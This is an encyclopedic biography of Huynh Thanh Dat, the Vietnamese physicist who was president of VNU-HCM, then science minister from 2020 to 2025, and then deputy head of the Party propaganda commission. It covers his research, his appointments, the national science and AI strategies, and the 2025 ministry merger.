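# Huynh Thanh Dat: physicist, university president and science minister of Vietnam

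## From physics student to university president, 1962–2020

Huynh Thanh Dat (Huỳnh Thành Đạt, born 26 August 1962) is a Vietnamese physicist, university administrator and Communist Party official. He was president of Vietnam National University Ho Chi Minh City (VNU-HCM), a state university system in the south of the country, from 2017 to 2020. He then served as Minister of Science and Technology until February 2025, when the Party moved him to its Central Propaganda and Mass Mobilization Commission, which handles ideology and public communication. Huynh is his family name, but Vietnamese speakers refer to people by the last part of the name, so he is called Dat. Scientific journals have printed his name as Huynh Thanh Dat, Dat Huynh Thanh and Thanh Dat Huynh.

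Nine universities in the city merged to form VNU-HCM in 1995, according to National Taiwan University, whose own university system signed an agreement with VNU-HCM in 2017. The members, which include the University of Science, the University of Information Technology and the University of Economics and Law, keep their own names and presidents. The system has a campus of about 645 hectares and answers directly to the prime minister, who also draws up its budget. Its president has the same rank as the minister of education, according to National Taiwan University. If so, Dat's move to the science ministry was closer to a transfer than a promotion. Vu Hai Quan, a later president, also left the university for the ministry, according to the Vietnam Journal of Science and Technology (2025).

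### How Vietnam chooses a minister

The Communist Party is Vietnam's only legal party, and its decision on senior appointments comes first. Every five years a national congress elects the Central Committee, which leads the Party between congresses. The Committee elects the Politburo, the small group at the top of the Party, from among its members. The Politburo decides where senior officials serve, and does so fairly openly. VietNamNet reported that in February 2025 the propaganda commission held a conference to announce the Politburo's decision on Dat's next post, and the commission's head handed him the document.

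Under the 2013 constitution, the prime minister nominates a minister, the National Assembly (the legislature) votes on the nominee, and the state president signs the appointment. Most deputies are Party members, and the Assembly seldom rejects a nominee. On the morning of 12 November 2020, it approved Dat with 92.9% of the vote, along with a health minister, a central bank governor and three Supreme People's Court judges. The lowest share among the six was 83.78%, for one of the judges, according to *National Assembly ratifies appointment of senior government officials, judges*, a report by the state broadcaster Voice of Vietnam (VOV). The percentages are still informative, since deputies can withhold support and some did. But a candidate needs standing inside the Party long before the Assembly votes, and Dat gained his while he was rising through the university.

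### Training

Dat comes from Mo Cay Nam district in Ben Tre, a province in the Mekong Delta. Most of the dates of his education come from a short CV on the website of the International Year of Basic Sciences for Sustainable Development 2022 (IYBSSD 2022). Its first entry, a bachelor's degree in physics from VNU-HCM in 1986, cannot be literally correct, because VNU-HCM did not exist until 1995.

The most likely awarding body is the old University of Ho Chi Minh City (Đại học Tổng hợp), a general university whose science departments became part of VNU-HCM in the 1990s. Lam Quang Vinh, a physicist of the next generation who later published with Dat, studied applied physics there from 1989 to 1993, according to Lam's *Lý lịch khoa học* (academic CV). This doesn't prove that Dat studied there, since the city's teacher-training university also taught physics. Successor institutions commonly count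 their predecessors' graduates as their own, which would explain the entry.

Dat took his doctorate in physics at VNU-HCM in 2000, fourteen years after his first degree. His CV lists two internships abroad between the degrees, in 1996 at "Sacramento University" in the United States, presumably California State University, Sacramento, and in 1999 at Bordeaux 1 in France. It does not give the subject or length of either. He was in Bordeaux the year before he received his doctorate, so his work there may have contributed to his thesis, but this is a guess from the dates.

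The courses Dat took after 2000 were all in management. He earned a certificate in leadership and education management from the National Institute of Education in Singapore in 2005, a year after becoming a vice president of VNU-HCM, and another in education management from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2014.

The CV also omits his associate professorship, a title Vietnam grants based on teaching and publications. Dat held it by July 2017, when the University of Information Technology used it in a report on a ceremony. VOV called him an associate professor of physics in 2020, and by 2025 VietNamNet was describing him as a former associate professor.

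### Tin oxide, quantum dots and gold

The CV has no thesis title either, but Dat's papers suggest that his field was the physics of thin films and very small particles. A contents list from the Institute of Physics at the Vietnam Academy of Science and Technology places him in the physics faculty of the University of Science and names him third among six authors on a paper about tin dioxide films. The group made the films by reactive magnetron sputtering, in which a plasma held in place by magnets knocks atoms off a metal target, and the atoms combine with oxygen and settle on a surface as a thin layer. Tin dioxide is useful because it is transparent and can conduct electricity. A solar cell needs such a coating on the side that faces the sun, to let light in and carry current out.

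Most of his later work is on solar cells. Lam lists twelve journal papers from 2012 to 2016 with Dat as a co-author. Seven are on quantum-dot solar cells, one is on the light that quantum dots emit, and four are on gold nanoparticles. The evidence that this co-author is the later minister is his name and address. In the one paper discussed at length below, he gave the address of VNU-HCM itself rather than that of a faculty, as one would expect of a vice president.

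A semiconductor absorbs light only if each photon has enough energy to lift an electron across the material's band gap, from a bound state to one in which it can move freely. A photon's energy in electronvolts is roughly 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres. Titanium dioxide, the porous white material at the base of these cells, has a gap of 3.2 electronvolts, so it absorbs only ultraviolet light, at wavelengths below about 400 nanometres, and leaves most of the sunlight unused. Coating it with a material that has a smaller gap lets the cell absorb more. Cadmium sulphide, with a gap of 2.25 electronvolts in bulk, absorbs up to about 550 nanometres, in the green. Cadmium selenide, at 1.7 electronvolts, absorbs past 700 nanometres, in the red.

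Quantum dots are crystals of such materials only a few nanometres across. An electron confined in so small a space needs more energy to break free, so the gap widens as the crystal shrinks, and a chemist can adjust the colours that the dots absorb by changing their size. Ha, Huynh and Lam (2014), in *The CdS/CdSe/ZnS Photoanode Cosensitized Solar Cells Based on Pt, CuS, Cu2S*, calculated diameters of 2 to 6 nanometres for their dots and estimated gaps of 1.97 to 2.7 electronvolts. (Huynh is Dat.)

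The three physicists printed titanium dioxide paste onto glass coated with a conducting layer of tin oxide, similar to the films in the sputtering paper. They heated the paste until it formed a sponge with about 120 square metres of surface per gram. They then dipped the sponge in a cadmium solution, rinsed it, dipped it in a sulphide solution and rinsed it again. Each round deposited a little more cadmium sulphide in the pores. They followed this with rounds with selenium and then a coat of zinc sulphide. Its band gap of 3.6 electronvolts makes it a barrier that protects the dots from corrosion and keeps electrons from leaking into the liquid that fills the cell. When light frees an electron in a dot, the electron moves into the titanium dioxide, leaves through the conducting glass, passes through the circuit and returns through a second electrode. The group tried platinum, lead sulphide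 and two copper sulphides for that electrode.

Their best cell, with platinum, turned 1.52% of the incoming light into electricity. Its voltage with no current flowing was 0.76 volts, and its short-circuit current was 4.79 milliamperes per square centimetre. Its fill factor, the fraction of the product of those two values that the cell could deliver as power, was 0.41. Multiplying all three gives an output of about 1.5 milliwatts per square centimetre, and the lamp supplied 100. Extra rounds of dipping made the film absorb more light but lowered the cell's efficiency, to 0.45% at worst. Ha and colleagues suggested that in an overloaded film, more of the freed electrons fall back into the gaps they left instead of escaping.

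These numbers are modest compared with an ordinary silicon rooftop panel, which converts around a fifth of the sunlight that hits it. The group was making some headway, though. In *Performance of CdS/CdSe/ZnS quantum dot-sensitized TiO2 mesopores for solar cells*, Ha, Vinh and colleagues (2013) had reached 1.06% with the same three coatings.

The group studied gold nanoparticles for medical purposes. It made them using microwaves, among other methods, and examined how they attach to antibodies against *E. coli* O157, a dangerous strain of the gut bacterium. A sensor can use such antibodies to capture the bacterium.

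It is hard to tell how much of this work was Dat's own. Ha Thanh Tung, whose doctorate on quantum dots Lam supervised, is first author of seven of the twelve papers, and another of Lam's doctoral students is first author of three. Dat is never first author and is last in ten papers, a position that laboratory scientists often reserve for the senior person who supervised or sponsored the work. The list covers only what he wrote with Lam, so his full output may be larger. But all twelve papers appeared while he was a vice president of a university system, and they look like the publications of an administrator who kept a connection with a laboratory.

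### Administrator and president

VietNamNet lists Dat's posts at VNU-HCM, in order, as head of administration, chief of staff, vice president and president. The IYBSSD 2022 CV gives dates only for the last two, 2004 and 2017. He was therefore 41 or 42 when he became vice president, and he held that post for about thirteen years before becoming president.

The president's powers over VNU-HCM's member universities extended to appointing their vice presidents. On 27 July 2017 Dat presented decisions by VNU-HCM's head to appoint or reappoint vice presidents at the University of Information Technology and the University of Economics and Law. The University of Information Technology's *An Announcement Ceremony of a formal Decision document* (2018), on another such appointment, lists him as both director of VNU-HCM (a common translation of the president's title) and secretary of its Party committee.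 Vietnamese state institutions have a Party organisation alongside their management, and at VNU-HCM Dat led both.

On 7 July 2017, in Dat's first months in the job, he signed a memorandum at VNU-HCM's headquarters with Ching-Ray Chang, president of the National Taiwan University System, a grouping of three institutions in Taipei. They agreed to exchange students and teachers, carry out joint research and set up scholarships. National Taiwan University called this the start of Taiwan's collaboration in higher education with institutions in Southeast Asia. That is a large claim from an interested party, and the university's announcement gives no student numbers or funding amounts. The initiative does not appear to have been Dat's alone. Taiwan's government had launched a policy of closer ties with Southeast Asia in 2016, the Taiwanese delegation travelled to Vietnam for the signing, and the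 head of Taiwan's representative office in the city attended. Dat accepted on behalf of a university system that, by the Taiwanese account, enrolled about as many students as its new partner.

Larger claims about his presidency raise the same difficulty. At the ceremony in February 2025, Nguyen Trong Nghia, the head of the propaganda commission, credited Dat with helping to raise VNU-HCM into the top rank of Vietnamese universities. Nghia was praising an incoming colleague, and VietNamNet's account of his remarks includes no ranking or other figure. Dat ran the university for about three years, after many more as one of its vice presidents, and the prime minister set its budget. Before crediting him personally with an improvement, one would want evidence that it began after 2017 and was specific to VNU-HCM.

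Greater autonomy, the main reform of the period in Vietnamese higher education, came from amendments to the Higher Education Law that the National Assembly passed in November 2018. The amendments applied to universities across the country. Dat was a deputy in the assembly at the time, so he took part in national legislation.

### Deputy and Central Committee member

Dat entered the National Assembly in 2007. Most Vietnamese deputies serve part-time and keep their ordinary jobs, so a university vice president could take a seat without giving up his post. Nghia counted three terms, which matches the elections of 2007, 2011 and 2016. The CV lists no month for the end of his membership, only the year 2020, when he became minister. He was therefore probably still a deputy when the Assembly voted on his appointment.

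His rise in the Party came later and was faster. IYBSSD 2022 dates two seats to 2015, one on the Party committee of Ho Chi Minh City and one on the national Central Committee. The first date fits, since the city's Party organisation held its congress in October 2015. The second is slightly off, because the 12th Party Congress, which elected a new Central Committee, met in January 2016. If Dat had sat on the Central Committee in 2015, he would have been a member of the previous one and in his third term by 2025. Nghia counted two terms, beginning in 2016 and 2021. The CV's compiler may have given both seats the year of the city congress.

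Dat was still a vice president of VNU-HCM when he joined the Central Committee, a body of about 200 people. He became the university's president the following year. He had been on the committee for almost five years when the prime minister proposed him for the ministry.

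## Minister of Science and Technology, 2020–2024

### Appointment and renewal

The post opened in September 2020, when the Politburo moved the minister, Chu Ngoc Anh, to Hanoi as deputy secretary of the city's Party committee. Hanoi's council then elected him chairman of the People's Committee, a post similar to mayor. Dat came from outside the ministry. Anh, who also had a doctorate in physics, had made much of his career there, running a department and becoming a deputy minister, according to Huong Quynh, a reporter for VietNamNet.

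Prime Minister Nguyen Xuan Phuc proposed Dat, and the deputies voted by secret ballot, according to DTiNews' *National Assembly approves cabinet members* (2020). Dat received 92.9%, the lowest share among the three Cabinet nominees. *NA confirms three nominees for ministerial positions* (Huong Giang, 2020) reports 95.45% for the health minister and 97.08% for the central bank governor. About a dozen fewer deputies voted for Dat than for the health minister. The other two nominees may have received more votes because they already worked at the top of the institutions they were to lead.

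When Phuc handed Dat his appointment decision, he told him to build practical links between companies, research institutes and universities, VietNamNet reported. Phuc also wanted proposals for "breakthroughs" in how the state managed science. Dat promised to build on the ministry's achievements and encourage cooperation between scientists in Vietnam and abroad.

Vietnam elected a new National Assembly in May 2021, and each new Assembly votes on the whole government. By then Pham Minh Chinh was prime minister. Huong Giang reported in *National Assembly confirms Cabinet nominations* that the Assembly approved Chinh's 26 nominees, including Dat, on 28 July. All 26 were members of the outgoing government and kept their posts, according to Vietnam Agriculture's *Mr. Le Minh Hoan was re-elected Minister of Agriculture and Rural Development* (2021).

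Some accounts have Dat taking office in 2021, probably because of this second vote. The Assembly's resolution appointed ministers for the 2021–2026 term without distinguishing newcomers from incumbents, to judge by VietnamPlus' *Resolutions on appointment of Cabinet members issued*. A start date taken from that resolution would leave out the eight months he had already served.

### The Viet A case

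The biggest scandal in the ministry's recent history began before Dat arrived. In early 2020, under Anh, the ministry commissioned a state-funded project to develop a COVID-19 test kit. The Military Medical Academy led the project, with a private company, Viet A, as its partner. Viet A then sold the kits as its own product at inflated prices, and police arrested its director in December 2021.

In January 2024 the Hanoi People's Court sentenced Anh to three years in prison for breaking the rules on managing state assets, and also convicted one of his former deputies. Nguyen Thanh Long, the health minister whom the Assembly had approved on the same morning as Dat, received 18 years for taking bribes. Dat was not among the 38 defendants. The ministry had commissioned the project about nine months before Dat took over, but the arrests and the trial came during his term.

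### The strategy to 2030

In *Thư chúc mừng của Bộ trưởng Huỳnh Thành Đạt* (2023), a letter to his staff for Vietnam's science day, Dat listed the ministry's responsibilities, which included research, intellectual property, product standards, the technology market, start-ups, and nuclear and radiation safety. But other ministries controlled much of what science depends on. The education ministry oversaw most universities, the finance ministry managed the budget, and the Ministry of Information and Communications handled telecommunications and digital affairs.

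The main plan of his term was the strategy for science, technology and innovation to 2030. Dat's office proposed it, and the prime minister adopted it as Decision 569 on 11 May 2022. The text, the Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Promulgating the Strategy for Development of Science, Technology and Innovation by 2030* (2022), has targets for two dates:

| Target | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in science and technology, share of GDP | 1.2–1.5% | 1.5–2% |
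| Spending on research and development, share of GDP | 0.8–1% | 1–1.2% |
| Share of research spending from outside the state | 60–65% | 65–70% |
| Full-time research staff per 10,000 people | 10 | 12 |
| Institutions with a regional or world ranking | 25–30 | 40–50 |

The strategy also called for international publications to grow by 10% a year, and patent applications and grants by 16–18% a year. Companies were to exploit 8–10% of granted patents commercially. More than half of economic growth was to come from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

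Funding was the obvious weak point. According to CSIRO's *Chiến lược phát triển khoa học, công nghệ* (2022), a summary of the strategy, the state was to spend at least 2% of its yearly budget on science and innovation. In June 2023 the Assembly's chairman, Vuong Dinh Hue, put the actual figure at 0.64%, in remarks published by Vietnam's national prosecution office, the Viện kiểm sát nhân dân tối cao. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because Hue's covered only recurrent spending, not investment. Hue argued that the state was willing to pay but lacked feasible projects to fund. Since ministries and research institutes have to come up with those projects, Dat's ministry was partly responsible for the shortage.

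The clearest outside measure of progress is the Global Innovation Index, which the World Intellectual Property Organization publishes every year. It combines about eighty indicators, from schooling and the quality of institutions to patents and high-technology exports. The strategy's target was a place in the top 40 by 2030. Vietnam ranked 42nd in 2020, just before Dat took office. It slipped to 44th in 2021 and 48th in 2022, then recovered to 46th in 2023 and 44th in 2024. Hue counted the 2022 rank, fourth in Southeast Asia, among the sector's achievements, but it was the lowest of Dat's term. The rankings don't show a breakthrough, but they are also weak evidence against Dat, because a science minister controls few of the indicators and a country can fall when others improve.

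### Patents and research rules

The ministry itself drafted the amendments to the Intellectual Property Law that the National Assembly passed on 16 June 2022. Most of them took effect at the start of 2023. The change that mattered most to scientists automatically gave research institutions, free of charge, the right to register patents on inventions from their state-funded research. The idea was that a university would be more likely to license or sell an invention if it owned the patent.

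In June 2023, five months after the law took effect, it was too early to tell whether this had worked. But Hue said that public institutes and universities were still paying too little attention to managing their intellectual property, and that the country had a large backlog of trademark and industrial design applications. He told the government to clear the backlog and prepare a pilot scheme for bringing state-funded inventions to market.

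Dat could change some rules on research grants without the Assembly. One rule had barred scientists from state projects for two years if an earlier project fell short, and had also affected the institution leading the project. This gave researchers a good reason to propose only work that was sure to succeed. Dat told the Assembly that the rule was gone, according to Viet Nam News' *Minister urges authorities to encourage scientists* (2023). He said that the ministry had set up a task force on the regulations and recently issued five new ones to restructure the national research programmes. By then it had approved 19 programmes, according to VOVWORLD's *NA debates hightech application to socioeconomic development* (2023).

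Abolishing the ban is the most concrete reform that Dat described in his own words, and it dealt with a real fault. It is harder to know whether scientists then took more risks. Dat could not change the wider framework, a 2013 science law, on his own. By December 2023 the ministry had asked 96 agencies to comment on its proposal to amend that law, according to its compilation of their replies, *Bản tổng hợp, giải trình, tiếp thu, ý kiến góp ý* (Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ, 2023). The Assembly passed a new law only in June 2025, after Dat had left the ministry.

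### Questions in the Assembly

Dat faced the Assembly's formal questioning for the first time on 7 June 2023, more than two and a half years after taking office. More than 120 deputies registered to question him, a record. The session lasted about two hours and only 32 got to speak, so Hue asked the rest to send their questions in writing. Viet Nam News mistakenly wrote that all the registered deputies had questioned him.

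Many of the questions were about research that is never put to use. Tran Thi Hong Thanh, a deputy from Ninh Binh province, asked why the technology market was still underdeveloped when the state had been reorganising its management of science and issuing policies since 2011. Dat answered that the ministry had issued regulations to promote technology transfer, that new technologies were in use in health care, telecommunications and transport, and that some sectors were now competitive internationally. His answer, as Viet Nam News reported it, did not explain why the market was still underdeveloped.

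Nguyen Dai Thang of Hung Yen province asked about the weak links between universities and business, the problem that Phuc had asked Dat to solve in 2020. Dat, who had run a large university system himself, said that universities and businesses had worked separately in the past and that recent policies were bringing them closer.

In his closing assessment, Hue said that few reputable intermediaries connected inventors with buyers. The national science funds were supposed to attract private money but still depended entirely on the state budget, and companies had trouble using the research funds that the law let them set aside from their own income. He also said that five high-technology farming zones existed on paper, but their infrastructure was behind schedule.

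The complaint predated Dat's term. Tuổi Trẻ's *Đề tài đi trước thời đại thì vẫn phải xin phép QH* recorded an earlier science minister, Nguyen Quan, answering deputies on 12 June 2015 about projects left "in the drawer" (session date from the Assembly's minutes, Quốc hội, 2015). Quan said some were ahead of their time and had to wait, while others had not found investors. Dat himself had raised the subject in his first science-day letter, which appears in BAVUTEX's *Bộ trưởng Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ chúc mừng* (2021). He wrote that scientific knowledge would stay in an ivory tower unless people spread it and put it to use.

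The sharpest exchange was about talent. Le Thanh Van, a deputy from Ca Mau province, asked which policy could produce a technological breakthrough. Dat said investment in research, in both money and policy, mattered most. Van replied that he was not satisfied, because only talented people could change Vietnam's technology. He named artificial intelligence (AI) first among the fields that needed them. Nguyen Lan Hieu of Binh Dinh province asked how Dat would attract such people to his own ministry. Do Chi Nghia of Phu Yen province called Dat's answers too general, VietNamNet (2023) reported. Nghia wondered why Vietnam had produced leading scientists during its wars but had so few now, when conditions were much better.

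Dat conceded that people were an important factor and said that attracting them had concerned him since his university days. His ministry was about to submit a plan for developing the country's intellectuals up to 2030. He blamed part of the difficulty on conflicting laws, including those on civil servants and finance. This was fair, since he could not rewrite the civil service law, but he did not answer Hieu's question about what he would do in his own ministry.

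Hue was kinder, saying that Dat had a firm grasp of his field, answered frankly and grew more confident as the session went on. Chairmen often end these sessions with praise, so the long list of problems Hue read out next is more informative.

"Please have trust in our scientists," Dat told the deputies that day, and he asked authorities at every level to give researchers more power over their work. Six months later, he received scientists visiting for the VinFuture Prize, a Vietnamese science award. DNHN's *Minister of Science and Technology greeted scientists attending VinFuture Prize* (2023) reports that he named a lack of funding and technology among the country's difficulties. He also described work on crops that tolerate salt and drought, and projects for the Mekong Delta, his home region, which rising seas threaten.

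### Artificial intelligence

Vietnam issued its first national AI strategy on 26 January 2021, less than eleven weeks after Dat's confirmation. Deputy Prime Minister Vu Duc Dam signed it on behalf of the prime minister, "at the proposal of the Minister of Science and Technology", according to the official text in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application Through 2030* (2021). Dat can have had only a small part in writing it. The strategy was already in preparation in 2020, when a team finished the background study, according to CSIRO's *Analytical report National strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2030* (2025).

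The strategy was meant to make Vietnam a centre for AI in Southeast Asia and the world. The country was to rank among the top five in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the top 60 worldwide in AI research, development and application by 2025, and among the top four and the top 50 by 2030. It was to have five well-known Vietnamese AI brands and one national centre for data storage and high-performance computing by 2025, and ten brands and three centres by 2030. The strategy did not specify which index to use for the rankings or what counted as a brand, so it would be hard to tell whether Vietnam had met those targets.

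Dat's ministry had to coordinate the work, report to the prime minister every year and review the results up to 2025. It also had to fund a national research programme, equip laboratories, support research groups at public universities and write the rules on AI and industrial property. Most of the legal work on possible harms went to other ministries. The Ministry of Public Security was to draft rules on privacy and human rights, and the Ministry of Justice rules on liability. The Ministry of Information and Communications was responsible for the law on data sharing and sandboxes, in which companies can try out new technology under separate rules.

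The government approved a new AI strategy in August 2026. It aims for Vietnam to rank in Southeast Asia's top three for AI research and development by 2030, according to Kim Loan's *Gov't approves National AI Strategy* (2026).

Dat spoke about AI mainly as an opportunity. On 22 September 2023, in Ho Chi Minh City, he opened AI4VN, an annual AI festival that his ministry had started in 2018. VietnamPlus' *Minister calls for preparation of workforce for AI ecosystem* (2023) reports that he called for a workforce that could make Vietnam the regional hub that the strategy described. In the same speech, he noted AI's tremendous recent advances and the wide variety of products based on it, according to *Vietnam AI Summit opens in Ho Chi Minh City* (2023) in the Party newspaper, Nhan Dan. When he met the VinFuture visitors that December, he mentioned research on using AI to forecast storms, floods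 and landslides.

He said little about risk. He came closest in his science-day letter of May 2023, where he wrote that the very fast development of new technologies had brought Vietnam's scientists great opportunities and challenges. He did not mention AI in the letter, and the challenge he described was keeping up. ChatGPT had been public for almost six months by then, and governments elsewhere were already debating how to regulate such systems.

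In June 2024, his ministry issued nine principles for developing AI responsibly. *Vietnam*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, identifies the document as Decision 1290 of 11 June and attributes it to the minister. Bui The Duy, a deputy minister, signed the official text on the minister's behalf, and Dat was on its distribution list (Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ, *Hướng dẫn một số nguyên tắc về nghiên cứu, phát triển*, 2024).

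The principles cover cooperation and innovation, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, human rights and dignity, support for users, and accountability. They follow the same order as the nine in Japan's draft AI research guidelines of 2017. Under the principles, developers should assess a system's risks before release, for example by testing it in a laboratory, and should have ways to shut it down or disconnect it from a network. If a system could affect someone's life, body, privacy or property, they should pay attention to whether they can explain its outputs. They should also try to prevent discrimination from biased training data, and make sure their systems respect Vietnamese values, among which the document includes patriotism, solidarity and discipline.

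All of this was voluntary, so developers faced no penalty for ignoring the document, and it gave the ministry no power to inspect their systems. The ministry called it version 1.0 and said that guidance without legal force was enough for the time being. Duy also did much of the public speaking about AI. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam looks to become AI hub in ASEAN by 2030* reported his presentation of the national strategy to the press, but mistakenly called him the minister. In VietNamNet's *Vietnam makes efforts to promote responsible AI development*, he argued that developers had to consider ethics from the design stage onwards, in their algorithms, data and training tools.

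## The 2025 ministry merger and his later posts

On 22 December 2024 To Lam, the Communist Party's general secretary, signed Resolution 57, the Politburo's plan for science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. The plan covered areas handled by two ministries, Dat's and the Ministry of Information and Communications. Less than two months later the ministries merged, and Dat lost his post.

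### Resolution 57

Some of the targets went well beyond the 2022 strategy that Dat's office had proposed, which aimed to raise research spending to 1–1.2% of GDP by 2030. The Politburo wanted 2%, and wanted at least 3% of the yearly state budget to go to science, innovation and digital transformation. It also wanted high-technology products to make up at least half of the country's goods exports, and the digital economy at least 30% of GDP (Bộ Chính trị [Politburo], 2024). Vietnam was to have at least five digital technology companies comparable to those in advanced countries, and to rank among Southeast Asia's top three in AI research and development. The 2021 AI strategy had aimed for the top four.

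Lam also took charge of carrying out the plan, as head of a steering committee for science and digital transformation that the Politburo set up on 10 January 2025. Three days later, a national conference on the resolution linked more than 15,000 sites and, by the official count, over 978,500 people. Science had rarely received so much political attention in Vietnam, but the main decisions now came from well above the science minister.

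Dat responded to the resolution at length in a Lunar New Year interview with the government's online newspaper at the end of January. Bavutex reprinted the interview. He called the resolution a rallying cry and an order to Vietnamese scientists at home and abroad. He mainly asked for legal reform, including laws that accept risk and delay as part of research and rules that would let people own research results and trade them like other goods. He also wanted companies to provide most of the new money. Deputies had pressed him on several of these problems in June 2023, and he still described them as work to be done.

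His account of progress was more positive than the figures supported. He said that Vietnam's standing in the Global Innovation Index had kept improving, but its latest rank was lower than in the year he took office. He also pointed to total factor productivity, whose share of economic growth had risen from 4.3% in 2001–2010 to 45.2% in 2016–2020, but the second period ended only weeks after he became minister.

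Dat said nothing in the interview about the coming merger. At his own ministry's review of 2024, Nguyen Manh Hung, the information minister, had described the merged ministry as the central force in carrying out Resolution 57, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Nguyen Manh Hung appointed Minister of Science and Technology* (2025). He compared the resolution to Resolution 10 of 1988, which gave farming households more control over their land and crops and helped to end Vietnam's food shortages. "Resolution 10 liberated labor; Resolution 57 liberates creativity," he said. He meant that the state should set goals for researchers and let them choose their methods, and that those who contribute to an innovation should profit from it.

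### The merger

The merger was part of a larger effort to shrink the state. The Party had called for fewer agencies and staff in Resolution 18 in 2017, but the largest cuts came only after Lam became general secretary in 2024. In February 2025 the government cut the number of ministries and ministry-level agencies from 22 to 17.

Merging the science and information ministries made sense because Resolution 57 treated research and digital transformation as one task. Keeping them separate had been especially awkward for AI, since the two ministries had shared the work on the national AI strategy.

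On the morning of 17 February, the Party's propaganda commission announced that the Politburo had made Dat one of the commission's deputy heads. The National Assembly approved the government's new structure at an extraordinary session the next morning. That afternoon it voted by secret ballot on ministers for four of the reorganised ministries and approved Hung for science and technology, according to Báo Hải Dương's *National Assembly approves appointment of 4 ministers of newly established ministries* (2025). Hung had been minister of the other ministry in the merger, and the merged ministry kept the name of Dat's old one.

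The merged ministry kept the core functions of both former ministries, except oversight of the media and publishing, which moved from the information ministry to the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism. It combined telecommunications and digital affairs with the work of Dat's old ministry.

The two old ministries had 42 units between them and the new one had 26, a cut of 38.1%. The new ministry employed 1,072 civil servants and 2,312 public employees, a separate legal category that covers most staff of state institutes and service centres. The Ministry of Science and Technology did not publish the earlier staff numbers alongside these, so the figures don't show whether the merger also cut jobs.

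The reason for choosing Hung over Dat can only be inferred. Both men were born in 1962 and sat on the Central Committee, so neither age nor Party rank distinguished them. Hung had run Viettel, the army's telecommunications company, before he became a minister, and digital transformation was the newer and more commercial half of the job. He had also argued publicly for the merged ministry before it existed.

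Much of the legal reform that Dat had asked for followed soon after he left. On 19 February, two days after his reassignment, the Assembly passed a resolution allowing trials of special rules for science and digital transformation, effective the same day. The drafting must have begun while he was minister. The new science law followed in June and amendments to the Intellectual Property Law in December, according to the justice ministry's register of legislation (Bộ Tư pháp, *Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ*).

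### Dat and the other displaced ministers

Eleven ministers led the bodies that the government reorganised that week, and there were six ministries for them afterwards. Five had to go elsewhere whatever their merits, and a minister could lose his place even if his ministry kept its name. The construction ministry absorbed the transport ministry, for example, but the transport minister took over the result. The five who left their ministries went to very different posts:

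| Minister | Field until February 2025 | Next post |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen Chi Dung | Planning and investment | Deputy prime minister |
| Le Minh Hoan | Agriculture | Vice chairman of the National Assembly |
| Nguyen Thanh Nghi | Construction | Standing deputy secretary of the Ho Chi Minh City Party committee |
| Hau A Lenh | Ethnic affairs | Party secretary of Ha Giang province |
| Huynh Thanh Dat | Science and technology | Deputy head of the Central Propaganda and Mass Mobilization Commission |

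Dung and Hoan clearly rose. Lenh became the most senior official in a small, remote province. Nghi became a deputy, as Dat did, but he was the standing deputy, who ranks first among several, and he held the post in the country's largest city. In August 2025 the Politburo made Nghi head of the Central Policy and Strategy Commission, Người Lao Động (2025) reported. A year later he was a member of the Politburo, according to the Ministry of Public Security's *Decision on Politburo and Secretariat’s third-round inspection over Executive Bureau* (2026).

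Dat's new post looks the weakest of the five. He had run his own ministry and sat in the cabinet, but was now one of several deputies who answered to the commission's head. Nguyen Van Nen, later the Party secretary of Ho Chi Minh City, had moved in the opposite direction. According to Người Lao Động, he was a deputy head of the propaganda commission before he became a minister, which suggests that a minister usually ranks higher.

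However, nothing suggests the transfer was a punishment. Dat kept his seat on the Central Committee, and when he arrived, the commission's head, Nguyen Trong Nghia, credited him with "key breakthroughs in science and technology" as minister, although VietNamNet reported no examples. Nghia's only explanation for the transfer was that the Party and the country faced new challenges.

The merger is enough to explain why Dat had to move, but the Politburo's reasons for giving him a lesser post than the others are unknown. The move was a demotion in terms of power, but it let him, at 62, stay in senior office until the next Party congress eleven months later.

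Many other officials were soon in the same position, because the reorganisation extended to the provinces. In a letter dated 4 May 2025, the Party's central office asked the leaders overseeing the provincial mergers to agree on principles for placing officials and to minimise complaints and ill feeling (Văn phòng Trung ương Đảng, 2025). Ha Giang, where Lenh had just arrived, merged with neighbouring Tuyen Quang that July. Ben Tre, Dat's home province, became part of Vinh Long.

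### Deputy head of the propaganda commission

The commission was formed earlier in February 2025 by merging the Party's propaganda body with its body for mass mobilization, the Party's term for relations with the population. It advises the Party's leaders on ideology, guides the press and publishers on political questions, and follows public opinion. Its work also covers culture, education and science, according to *Phân công công tác lãnh đạo Ban Tuyên giáo Trung ương* (Văn Chung, 2026), a report on how its leaders later divided their duties. Dat's background as a physicist who had run a university system and a ministry was therefore more relevant to the commission than its name suggests.

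Nghia told the ceremony that propaganda work needed a digital transformation, and said he expected Dat to be especially useful in explaining policy to the public. Dat promised to improve ideological communication, strengthen public trust and help carry out national policies. He also returned to themes from his years as minister, saying that Vietnam's development depended on skilled workers, science and digital innovation.

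There is little record of his work after the transfer. Minh Quân reports in *Appointing 2 Deputy Departments of the Central Propaganda and Mass Mobilization Commission* that Dat presented appointment decisions at a personnel conference in Ho Chi Minh City on 18 August 2025. The commission was promoting two of its officials, Pham Thu Huong and Tran Quoc Phuong Duy, to deputy director of its Department of Localities 3. Dat said he was confident that they would do the job well. The event shows that he was still a deputy head and a Central Committee member six months after his transfer, but it reveals little about his influence.

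### After the 14th Party Congress

On 4 November 2025 the Politburo put an army general, Trinh Van Quyet, in charge of the commission (Thuy Dung, *Politburo decisions on personnel work announced*, 2025). In January 2026 the 14th Party Congress elected a new Central Committee of 200 members, 113 returning and 87 new (Đại biểu Nhân dân, *Composition of the 14th Party Central Committee*, 2026).

It is unconfirmed whether Dat kept his Central Committee seat. VGP's *List of 200 official and alternate members elected to 14th Party Central* would settle this. His re-election is unlikely because he was 63, and the Party normally expects Central Committee members to be no older than about 60 when they stand again. It makes exceptions, mostly for its top leaders, but did not make one for Hung, who was the same age and still a minister. Hung was a "former member" by April, according to Hoang (2026)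 in *Transfer of responsibilities for the Minister of Science and Technology*.

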